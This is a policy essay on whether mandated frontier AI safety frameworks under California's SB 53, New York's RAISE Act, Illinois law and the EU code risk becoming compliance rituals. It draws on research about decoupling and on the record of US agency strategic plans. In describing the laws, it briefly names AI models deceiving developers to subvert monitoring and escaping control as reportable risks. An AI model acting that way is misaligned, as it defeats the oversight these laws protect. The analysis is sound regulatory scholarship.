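# Will legally required AI safety frameworks become compliance rituals?

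## What AI laws require developers to write

Laws in California and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to write down how they assess and limit the risk that their systems cause a catastrophe. Governments have long required public bodies to write plans, and many of those plans became compliance rituals. The organisations still formally met the legal requirement, but the plans stopped affecting the decisions that lawmakers wanted them to affect. Will the same happen to the documents that AI developers write?

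Part of the answer lies in the wording of the laws, which leave more to the companies than a first reading suggests.

### Frontier models and the first frameworks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Developers use an enormous amount of computation to train these models on text, code and images, and do not fully know what a model can do until people test it. For example, a model that has learned to do biology homework well may also have learned to explain how to culture a pathogen.

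Safety frameworks are a response to that uncertainty. In them, a company usually promises that if tests show a model has reached some level of dangerous capability, it will put certain protections in place before going further. Developers began writing frameworks before any law required it, partly because governments asked. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that Britain encouraged AI companies to publish their safety policies ahead of the summit it hosted in November 2023. The government said publication would show how companies were carrying out their voluntary commitments, would let them share safety practices, and might raise the public trust on which AI adoption partly depends. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, leading companies signed further commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies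 (CSIS) in Washington, counts 20 signatories and says that companies were also motivated by a preference for flexible arrangements that leave the decisions to them.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and imposed duties on the owners of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The State of California's SB 53 (2025), which became law a year later, was much closer to existing company practice. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, and objected only that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. This makes the law's effect harder to judge, because a framework that looks substantive in 2026 may owe its substance to what the company chose to do before the law rather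 than to the law itself.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law made California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

A developer's duties depend on the computing power used to train its models and on its revenue. Legally, a frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and has a short list of duties. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to write a framework, so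 a start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing could train a frontier model without writing one.

The statute covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The developer's model must foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes mass unemployment, election manipulation and separate harms to a thousand different users.

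A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with," and conspicuously publish a frontier AI framework, the document that describes how it approaches ten topics:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
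4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a fresh disclosure;
7. securing unreleased model weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which anyone needs in order to run a copy of the model) against theft or tampering;
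8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The statute requires a developer to describe its own approach to safety. It sets no threshold of dangerous capability, names no test, prescribes no mitigation, and does not forbid the release of a model that crosses the company's own line. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the developer must describe its policy on third parties but does not have to hire any. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, just as it would by failing to publish one.

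The more specific a company's framework is, the more ways the company can break the law. Suppose one company writes that it will not release a model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon until two safeguards have passed a stated test. Another writes that it considers biological risks carefully and applies proportionate mitigations. Both have addressed topics 2 and 3. If the first company releases its model with one safeguard untested, the attorney general has a case, but it is hard to think of anything the second could do that would plainly breach its text. The statute discourages vagueness somewhat, because it also penalises a company for failing to publish a "compliant" document, and the state could argue that generalities do not describe an approach. How much detail a framework needs is still undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with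 Scott Singer as its lead writer, lists this among the choices California has to make while it implements the law.

A company can also change the commitments in its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, including one that weakens a commitment, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. A new rule can therefore govern decisions inside the company for up to 30 days before anyone outside reads it. The statute doesn't specify what counts as a good justification.

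The framework is a standing document, but developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day of its release. Much of the report is clerical: a web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under the framework, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow the framework for that model. Developers may include all of this in the longer technical document, often called a system card, that companies already tend to publish with a new model.

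Other documents go only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The one category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

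The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the summaries of internal use through records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated incident data. Outsiders who want to check whether a company follows its framework must therefore rely on the framework itself, the transparency reports and any leaked information.

The statute also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management. It forbids large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. Statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law.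 They must then describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, only the attorney general can sue for it, and the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. For a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. For the leading developers, it is a far smaller share. The statute doesn't say how to count violations, so the total could be higher if a court counted them generously. The fine alone seems unlikely to change a decision about a major release. Developers may be more concerned about damage to their reputation and about a proven breach being used as evidence in lawsuits over a later accident.

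### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad obligations without enough specificity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the resulting amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026 and which brought the act into line with California's, with effect from 1 January 2027. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's ten topics almost word for word, but one change could matter. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York also gives an office within its Department of Financial Services the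 power to make rules, so the state could later define how much detail is required. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, and a developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule for its internal-use summaries.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that it was the third state to impose such duties and the first to add a yearly audit by an independent third party. The ten topics in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) are the same as California's. Large developers must register with the state from 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start only on 1 January 2028. The act gives no separate start date for transparency reports, so they seem to fall under its general date of January 2027. Companies would then have to summarise assessments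 made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should not matter in practice, because any company above the thresholds will probably have written a framework for California.

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American rules do. It puts duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and it presumes that risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, can also designate smaller ones. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, as of May 2026, of three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between the two thresholds. These are outsiders' estimates and may miss some models. The European definition of harm is also wider and includes threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation.

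The act's wording of these duties is broad, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the details. Signing is voluntary. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can show compliance with the act by adhering to the code, while other providers have to show it some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

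That chapter requires much more writing than any American statute. A signatory's framework must set out and justify tiers of risk and the criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable. It must also outline the protections for each tier, estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence a decision to proceed. At least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, the company must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment must include any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them, whereas SB 53 does not require developers to record their own lapses. Each update to the framework needs a changelog that explains how and why the text changed.

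Developers must write a separate Model Report for each model. This is broadly the European counterpart of California's transparency report, but much more demanding. For instance, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the regulator can judge the results for itself. A company must update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or is about to be replaced. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Companies must report the theft of model weights within five days, even if no one is harmed.

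The European public, though, may see less than the Californian public does. Californian frameworks are public, although companies may redact parts of them. In Europe, companies give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them. Under Measure 10.2 of the chapter, they publish only a summary, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

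The EU phased in its duties. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement delayed by a year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market, enforcement begins in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The National Law Review reports that a 2026 package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the AI Act but left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order companies to reduce risk, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €10 billion in turnover,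 the maximum fine is €300 million. The Commission has said it will continue to use technical discussions with companies first, so the maximum may not indicate what companies will actually pay.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
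| Who writes one | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Signatories with systemic-risk models, presumed from 10^25 operations |
| What the framework must do | Describe the company's approach to ten topics | Describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten | Describe its approach to the same ten | Set and justify risk tiers, acceptance criteria and protections |
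| Who can read it | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | AI Office in full; public summary where necessary |
| Review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | Every 12 months or sooner, including lapses |
| Notice of changes | Within 30 days, with reasons | Same | Same | To the AI Office within 5 business days, with changelog |
| Report for each model | By release | By release | By release, with machine-readable summaries | By release, with limited delay allowed |
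| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Under the AI Act, the higher of €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### Federal preemption

Federal action could override all three state laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, meaning that a federal statute displaces state law on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order from President Donald Trump set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt a light national standard that would override state AI laws.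 By then, legislation to preempt state AI laws had failed twice, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026). A June 2026 executive order gave companies a voluntary way to show the federal government their models before release, but it does not displace any state law.

SB 53 has so far remained in force despite all this. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (July 2026) lists the framework, the transparency reports and the incident reports as duties in effect. In November, Ziosi wrote that the California law was still being implemented and that the federal government had yet to settle its own approach. Preemption remains possible, but the EU code would still commit its signatories to a written framework.

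### Where to look for precedent

There is less than a year of Californian frameworks to study, and the other two states' laws are not yet in force. Older mandated plans have a longer record, which is relevant if the people who wrote them were in a similar position to AI developers.

Under SB 53 the developer decides what counts as a dangerous capability, chooses the safeguards, runs or commissions the tests, and reports how they went. Ziosi explains that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. Legislatures have long let their own agencies design and report on their own practices in a similar way. A department required by law to plan picks its goals, selects the measures of success and collects the figures by which others will judge it, often because nobody outside knows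 the work well enough to do so. The comparison with a company is imperfect, since a department has no competitors and few trade secrets, and depends for its budget on the same legislature that ordered the plan. But the official drafting a strategic plan and the employee drafting a frontier AI framework face much the same choice about how precise to be, because a goal precise enough to guide a decision also lets outsiders see when the organisation misses it.

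## What makes a required plan a compliance ritual

A required plan can fail because it is vague, but even a precise plan can go unread, or just describe what people were going to do anyway. Sociologists use terms such as ritualism, decoupling and symbolic compliance for these kinds of failure. People outside the field tend to use the terms interchangeably, which is a mistake when checking a plan, because evidence of one failure is often not evidence of another.

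### Means that outlive their ends

The sociologist Robert Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, explains why officials in orderly bureaucracies sometimes behave so stupidly. A large organisation needs reliable staff, so it teaches them to care about the rules somewhat more than the work requires, as a margin of safety. Officials then become attached to the rules themselves rather than their purpose, and obedience, which started as a means, becomes "an end-in-itself". They go on to apply a rule even in cases its writers didn't foresee.

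Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau decided that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica with Byrd, on a ship under the American flag, to a base on land that Americans had explored and claimed. Treating the base as American soil would have meant taking a position on an international question, which the bureau had no authority to do, so its officials were not cheating or even being lazy.

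Half a century later, *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite 2007) applied the idea to regulation, drawing on some two decades of watching inspectors at work in American, English and Australian nursing homes. It defines ritualism as accepting the approved means of reaching a regulatory goal while losing sight of the goal. One variety, documentation ritualism, consists of getting "the documents right and the care wrong". For instance, two Chicago inspectors found that the care assistants in one home could not see the residents' care plans. When one of the inspectors asked what the plans were for, a nurse answered, "To show the state surveyors, that's what." Plans that assistants cannot see are useless for care, but the inspectors later explained that many homes kept the paperwork from assistants in case they wrote something in it that got the home into trouble.

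A required plan is a compliance ritual when the paperwork exists but the decisions lawmakers care about come out as they would have without it. The nursing home's care plan failed in this way. In Balchen's case, by contrast, the residence rule did decide the outcome, against any sensible purpose it could have had. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so both a cynic and someone who sincerely believes that a complete file is the same thing as good care can produce a compliance ritual.

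### Failures that look alike

The usual name for the gap between an organisation's official policies and its actual work is "decoupling", from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). Meyer and Rowan argue that to survive, an organisation must be seen as properly run as well as being efficient. Outsiders judge this partly by whether it has the departments, programmes and policies they expect, but these often suit the work badly. For example, a government-prescribed curriculum may be wrong for a school's pupils. Enforcing it strictly would make the teaching worse, but the school would lose its standing if it openly dropped the curriculum, so it keeps the curriculum on paper and leaves the teachers alone. Meyer and Rowan list several symptoms of decoupling, including "ambiguous or vacuous" goals, ceremonial inspections and missing data on results. Their article is a theory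 with illustrations, so it explains why such gaps would arise but doesn't show how common they are.

Decoupling, a gap between a firm's policy and its practice, can arise without anyone intending it. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinationals through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended.

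A gap between a plan and actual practice doesn't prove that the plan is a ritual. Suppose a law makes a hospital plan to see every emergency patient within four hours, and the plan cuts the average wait from nine hours to six. If the average then stays at six, the hospital misses its target for years even though the plan has helped patients. Judging AI frameworks is more awkward in the opposite case, where a company writes down exactly what it already does. The document then matches the company's practice but changes nothing.

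The usual idea of decoupling also misses plans that people follow faithfully to no effect. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) adds a gap between what an organisation does and what its policy is supposed to achieve. An AI developer might run every test in its framework, delay releases when the results are bad, and still miss the danger because the tests measure the wrong thing. That failure could be catastrophic, but the framework wouldn't be a compliance ritual, because it changed the developer's decisions.

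Symbolic compliance, unlike a compliance ritual, requires an audience. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do about it. American employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her co-authors treat these as symbolic structures, which signal attention to the law whether or not they prevent discrimination. The civil rights statutes did not explicitly require any of them, so an employer could comply symbolically without having a mandated plan. A mandated plan can also be a ritual without impressing anyone, if it is filed away and no regulator or court ever looks at it.

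*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Its more worrying finding is that judges became more willing over time to treat the mere presence of compliance structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. The paper calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that courts take their idea of compliance from the organisations that the law regulates.

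*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes a harassment case, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, in which the employer's procedure required the employee to complain first to her supervisor, the person she was accusing. The policy also didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. The court still ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do". The paper counts a judge as deferring to an employer's structure, such as a complaint procedure, only if the judge ignored the question of whether it was adequate, paid the question lip service, or relied on the structure despite admitting its flaws. By that fairly narrow standard, judges deferred in 20 to 30 percent of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, the rate rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s.

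Employers gained a lot from this deference. In Krieger and colleagues' statistical model, each structure that a judge deferred to was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. That is nearly as large as the fall when a judge had examined a structure and found it adequate. Some judges may have decided first and cited the policy afterwards, and their written opinions can't show whether they did. Either way, employers could learn from the rulings that a policy could protect them in court even if it didn't work. A developer sued after an accident could similarly point to its published framework, though a judge might examine it more closely if many people had died.

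Some symbolic structures did work. Krieger and her co-authors cite Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), who found that agreements with goals and timetables, which someone held the employer to, increased the number of women and minority managers. Diversity training and networking programmes did little to increase it.

Boilerplate is a fault in the text alone: it is so general, or so widely copied, that it contains nothing specific about the organisation that signs it. A plan can be a ritual without being boilerplate. When regulators made one American nursing home put goals in its care plans, the staff wrote a goal for one resident that probably appears in no other home's files: "Will not put food items in purse 3 of 7 days in week".

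The purse goal is also an example of gaming, which means meeting the letter of a requirement in a way that defeats its purpose. The home had to set goals, so it set ones it could hardly miss. But gaming can change behaviour a great deal, which a ritual by definition does not. For example, Braithwaite and colleagues warn that if inspectors count the residents at the activities programme, staff will wheel in sleeping residents to raise the count.

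### Two tests

A required plan passes the counterfactual test if a specific decision would have come out differently without it. For example, a launch may have slipped three weeks while engineers repeated a failed test, or money may have moved from one programme to another. A claim that the plan "has strengthened our safety culture" isn't enough, because it doesn't identify a decision. The decision must also be of the kind that lawmakers cared about, and the plan must have moved it in the direction they wanted.

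Nobody can observe what would have happened without the plan, so in practice the test relies on indirect evidence: dated minutes, early drafts, the organisation's behaviour before the requirement, and the behaviour of similar organisations that never had one. This evidence will miss some real effects. Staff who know that a plan forbids something may stop proposing it, in which case the most effective plan leaves the least evidence. The result also depends on the baseline. A framework that delayed a release passes when compared with no framework, but not when compared with the voluntary one the company would have kept anyway.

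The breach test is easier to run, since it needs only the text. It asks what someone would have to observe to conclude that the organisation had broken its plan. Take two invented sentences from AI frameworks:

- "We apply appropriate mitigations."
- "Before each release we run the model on our 40 network-intrusion exercises. If it completes 10 or more without human help, the head of security blocks outside access within 24 hours, until a repeat run scores below 10."

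If the company that wrote "appropriate mitigations" releases a model with no protections, it can say that it judged none to be appropriate. If it adds a filter and attackers get around it in an afternoon, it can say that the filter was appropriate given what it knew at the time. A violation could be clearly shown almost only by evidence of what somebody was thinking, such as an email from the person in charge admitting that the protections were inadequate and ordering the release anyway.

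A company could violate the longer sentence in half a dozen ways. It might have released a model with no test log. The log might show 12 completed exercises while access records show customers still using the model two days later. Someone might have restored access after a repeat run scored 11. An investigator with the records could find any of these violations without knowing anything about AI.

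The sentence still doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets at each exercise or which tools it may use, so a half-hearted test could keep the score at nine. It also lets the company swap in harder exercises next year, and 10 might be the wrong threshold. The breach test can show that a promise is breakable, but not that keeping it would make anyone safer.

A precise commitment also doesn't ensure that anyone checks whether it is kept. Care plans for residents at risk of pressure sores often require staff to turn them every two hours, which is easy to test. Braithwaite and colleagues report a 2003 study by Bates-Jensen and colleagues in which the records showed 95 percent of these residents on a two-hour schedule. When the researchers watched in person, which was the only way to see the breaches, they found that 78 percent were not being moved even every three hours.

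Vague standards can be enforced effectively if a competent person applies them. *The Politics of Legalism*, by Braithwaite and Braithwaite, found that precise rules are not necessarily enforced more consistently than vague ones. American nursing homes had over 500 federal standards, and inspectors coped by checking some and forgetting others. Australian homes had 31 broad standards, and different inspectors' total scores for the same home agreed almost perfectly (0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is complete agreement). Agreement on whether a home was "homelike" was still 0.77 to 0.89, because the inspectors asked the residents. Agreement between American inspectors was far lower. Braithwaite and colleagues admit that the comparison rests on small samples and flawed designs, but years of fieldwork supported the same conclusion.

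A commitment to "appropriate mitigations" might constrain a company if an inspector could enter it, question its engineers and rule on what was appropriate. SB 53 provides for no inspectors, so how much a Californian framework constrains a company depends mostly on the framework's wording.

### Hard cases

A required plan that nobody reads is not a ritual if writing it changes a decision. Suppose an official at a water company has to write a flood plan and notices while drafting it that both backup pumps stand in the same basement. The company moves one, and no one opens the plan again. The first plan was useful because the official had to write it, but if the official then updates it every year by changing only the date, those later editions are rituals.

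A safety framework copied from another developer can still constrain the company that adopts it. Landlords copy standard leases from one another word for word, and they still evict tenants under them. Similarly, if a developer copies a rival's capability threshold and the action it triggers, and later holds back a model because of it, the framework has worked. Copying is a reason for suspicion, mainly because people who copy a commitment may never have worked out whether they could keep it, but it doesn't prove that the framework is a ritual.

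Some plans are detailed but impossible to carry out, and the sociologist Lee Clarke coined the term "fantasy documents" for them. A city's plan to evacuate a million people in six hours along two roads would pass the breach test, since anyone could time the evacuation, but the breach would be discovered only on the day of the disaster. Before then, the plan can be judged by whether it changes the city's preparations. If the city buys buses and widens a road because of it, the plan has some substance, even though the six-hour target is absurd. If the city does nothing, the plan is a ritual, and probably a harmful one, because residents who trust it may make no arrangements of their own.

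A plan that an organisation writes only to win funds is the hardest of these to classify. Meyer and Rowan observe that prestigious structures make loans, donations and investments easier to obtain, so an organisation can have excellent reasons to produce a document that its own staff ignore. Such a plan changes the funder's decision rather than the organisation's, and whether that makes it a ritual depends on the purpose of the law. Suppose a town hires a consultant to write an 80-page flood plan so that it can get a grant for a wall it has already designed. If legislators wanted towns to think about floods, the plan is a ritual. But if they wanted to steer grants towards the towns at greatest risk, and the funder uses accurate flood maps from the plan to do so, the requirement has worked even if the mayor never opens the document.

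### Decay, emptiness at birth and improvement

All of this describes a plan at one moment. A plan that changes nothing today may never have changed anything, or it may have changed a good deal once and since lost its effect. Another may have begun as a formality and gained substance as the people who wrote it learned how to use it.

Researchers disagree about whether required plans are likely to start out empty, become empty over time or improve. Merton argues that rules begin as useful and only "in time become symbolic in cast". Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations adopt structures for the sake of appearances, so many of those structures should be empty from the start. Braithwaite and colleagues give a political reason to expect the same, because leaders who would rather deregulate, but whose voters demand action, like rules that look tough and force little change. But Bromley and Powell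 see growing pressure on organisations to bring their practice into line with their policies, so empty plans could improve.

To tell whether a plan decayed into a ritual, was empty from the start or improved, a researcher needs several editions of it and a record of the decisions made under each. If the researcher can trace six decisions to the first yearly edition, four to the second, one to the third and none to the fourth, the plan decayed. A run of zeros means it was empty from the start, and a run of zero, one, three and five means it improved. Occasionally a single observation is enough. In New South Wales in 1988, state inspectors visited a nursing home on a Friday, federal inspectors were due on the Monday, and over the weekend the home produced care plans for 105 residents.

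A plan may grow longer and more polished every year while its influence shrinks, because the staff who write it have become better at writing plans, so the text alone can mislead. A plan may also stop changing decisions because it succeeded. If engineers now run a safety test out of habit, the paragraph requiring it no longer changes what they do, and the counterfactual test can't distinguish this success from decay. The difference shows when the requirement lapses or a new manager wants to save money. Engineers should keep running the safety test for a while if it has become a real habit, whereas a ritual leaves no habit to continue.

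A required plan can also become a ritual when the people who review it grow less strict. In Edelman's sample, judges' scrutiny weakened over the decades, so the same grievance procedure would have protected an employer better in 1995 than in 1975, a change that the employers' documents alone would not have shown.

A comparison of AI frameworks over time can start with the voluntary ones that came before the law. If a company held back a model under its voluntary framework, then released a comparable one under the framework SB 53 requires, with the same test results and no better protections, that would be an early sign that its framework was decaying into a ritual. A single year of Californian frameworks could show only which ones were empty from the start.

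## Ritual in the strategic plans of US federal agencies

US federal agencies have had to produce strategic plans since 1997, so there are nearly thirty years of editions to compare. Congress's auditors have surveyed the agencies' managers seven times, with questions that included whether they use performance figures to make decisions. Few other required plans have such a long record of both the documents and their use.

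### The budgeting system of the 1960s

The federal government had tried something similar in 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson ordered most civilian agencies to adopt the planning-programming-budgeting system (PPBS), which Robert McNamara had introduced at the Defense Department. Agencies had to group their activities by objective, compare the costs and benefits of different ways to reach each objective, and project their spending several years ahead. The analysis was supposed to shape each agency's next budget. In 1971 the Nixon administration told agencies they no longer had to submit the PPBS documents.

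The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), argued that PPBS demanded calculations nobody knew how to make. Agencies complied by producing masses of figures that their own leaders couldn't use. Allen Schick, in *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973), put more of the blame on how the government introduced the system. Budget offices kept preparing budgets as they always had, while separate teams of analysts wrote the new documents, so the analysis rarely reached the people who decided the amounts. If Wildavsky was right, a better-run version would have failed too. On Schick's account, required analysis might still work if officials used it in meetings where they were already making decisions.

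### The Government Performance and Results Act

Congress tried again with the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 (GPRA). Legislators worried that agencies focused on their activities, such as the number of grants they made, and paid too little attention to the results. In 1992 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had found that many agencies collected figures on individual programmes, but few had information about results that they could use to manage the agency as a whole.

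GPRA set up a repeating cycle:

1. The agency writes a strategic plan with six elements: its mission, its long-term goals, the strategies and resources for reaching them, the link between those goals and its yearly ones, the outside factors that could get in the way, and its use of programme evaluations.
2. While writing the plan, it consults Congress and asks for the views of others.
3. Each year it writes a performance plan, with measurable goals for the programmes in its budget.
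4. After the year ends, it reports how it did. If it missed a goal, it must explain why and say what it will do about it.

Suppose an agency runs job training. Its strategic plan might set the goal of getting unemployed people into lasting work, and its annual plan might include a target that 60 percent of trainees have jobs six months after the course. If only 52 percent do, the agency has to explain the shortfall in its report.

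Agencies submitted their first strategic plans in September 1997 and their first yearly reports in 2000. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, reviews the documents. Like California's SB 53, the 1993 act lists topics to cover and lets the author choose the goals, but unlike SB 53 it set no penalty for missing them.

### The first drafts

GAO reviewed draft strategic plans from 27 agencies in the summer of 1997. Its *Managing for Results* (1998) reports that 21 of the drafts lacked at least one of the six required elements, and just over a quarter of the drafts lacked three or more. By the end of September, all 24 final plans that GAO reviewed contained at least some discussion of every element.

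A reviewer with a checklist got agencies to fill the gaps within about two months, but "some discussion" is a low standard. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed two objectives for its compensation and pension programmes, to evaluate them and to "modify these programs, as appropriate". It could meet the second whether or not it changed anything. The Treasury's plan gave its tax-collecting arm, the Internal Revenue Service, a role in reducing counterfeiting, money laundering and drug smuggling, but the service's own plan had no strategy for any of them. Some agencies did better. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services said it would judge its effort to reduce illegal drug use partly by the rate of drug-related deaths among people aged 15 to 65, which could show that the effort was failing.

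*Warning* (Freeman and Antonelli 1997), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, collected stranger examples from the drafts. The Department of Labor listed more positive media coverage as a goal. The housing department gave "Reduce percent of vacant public housing units to X% by the Year __" as a sample measure. Freeman and Antonelli wanted a smaller government and were looking for the worst cases, so their list doesn't show what a typical draft was like.

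Freeman and Antonelli's criticism shows why an official might prefer to be vague. They also attacked some of the most precise goals in the drafts. When a Labor Department office set a target number of people to be indicted each year, they called it a quota. When the Fish and Wildlife Service aimed to get 20 species off the endangered list by 2002, they warned that the agency might take private property to do so. An agency that wrote nothing definite would be accused of empty rhetoric, but not of setting quotas or planning to seize land.

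### More measures, little more use

GAO sent out its surveys in 1997, 2000, 2003, 2007, 2013, 2017 and 2020. For the 2013 survey, it drew a random sample of 4,391 from about 148,300 middle and senior civilian managers at the 24 largest agencies, and 69 percent replied. The 1997 survey serves as a baseline because agencies were then finishing their first plans.

GPRA gave managers more performance measures. According to GAO's *Managing for Results* (2013), the share of managers who said their programmes had such measures rose from 76 percent in 1997 to 88 percent in 2007, then fell to 83 percent in 2013. The measures also became more varied. GAO's *Results-Oriented Government* (2004) found that between 1997 and 2003 managers reported significant increases in all five types of measure covered by its survey, including measures of whether a programme was achieving its intended results.

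Managers' reported use of performance information barely changed between 1997 and 2013 for most of the tasks GAO asked about. They reported using it less to adopt new approaches or change work processes between 1997 and 2000, just as the first plans and reports were coming out. Between 2007 and 2013, they reported using it more to develop programme strategy and to refine performance measures. Its use for refining measures had declined earlier, and only returned to about its 1997 level.

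GAO later combined 11 survey questions into an index of use that runs from 1 ("no extent") to 5 ("very great extent"). The average was 3.46 in 2007, 3.41 in 2013 and 3.39 in 2017. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2015) concludes that reported use generally did not improve between 2007 and 2013. The 2017 score was significantly lower than the 2007 score.

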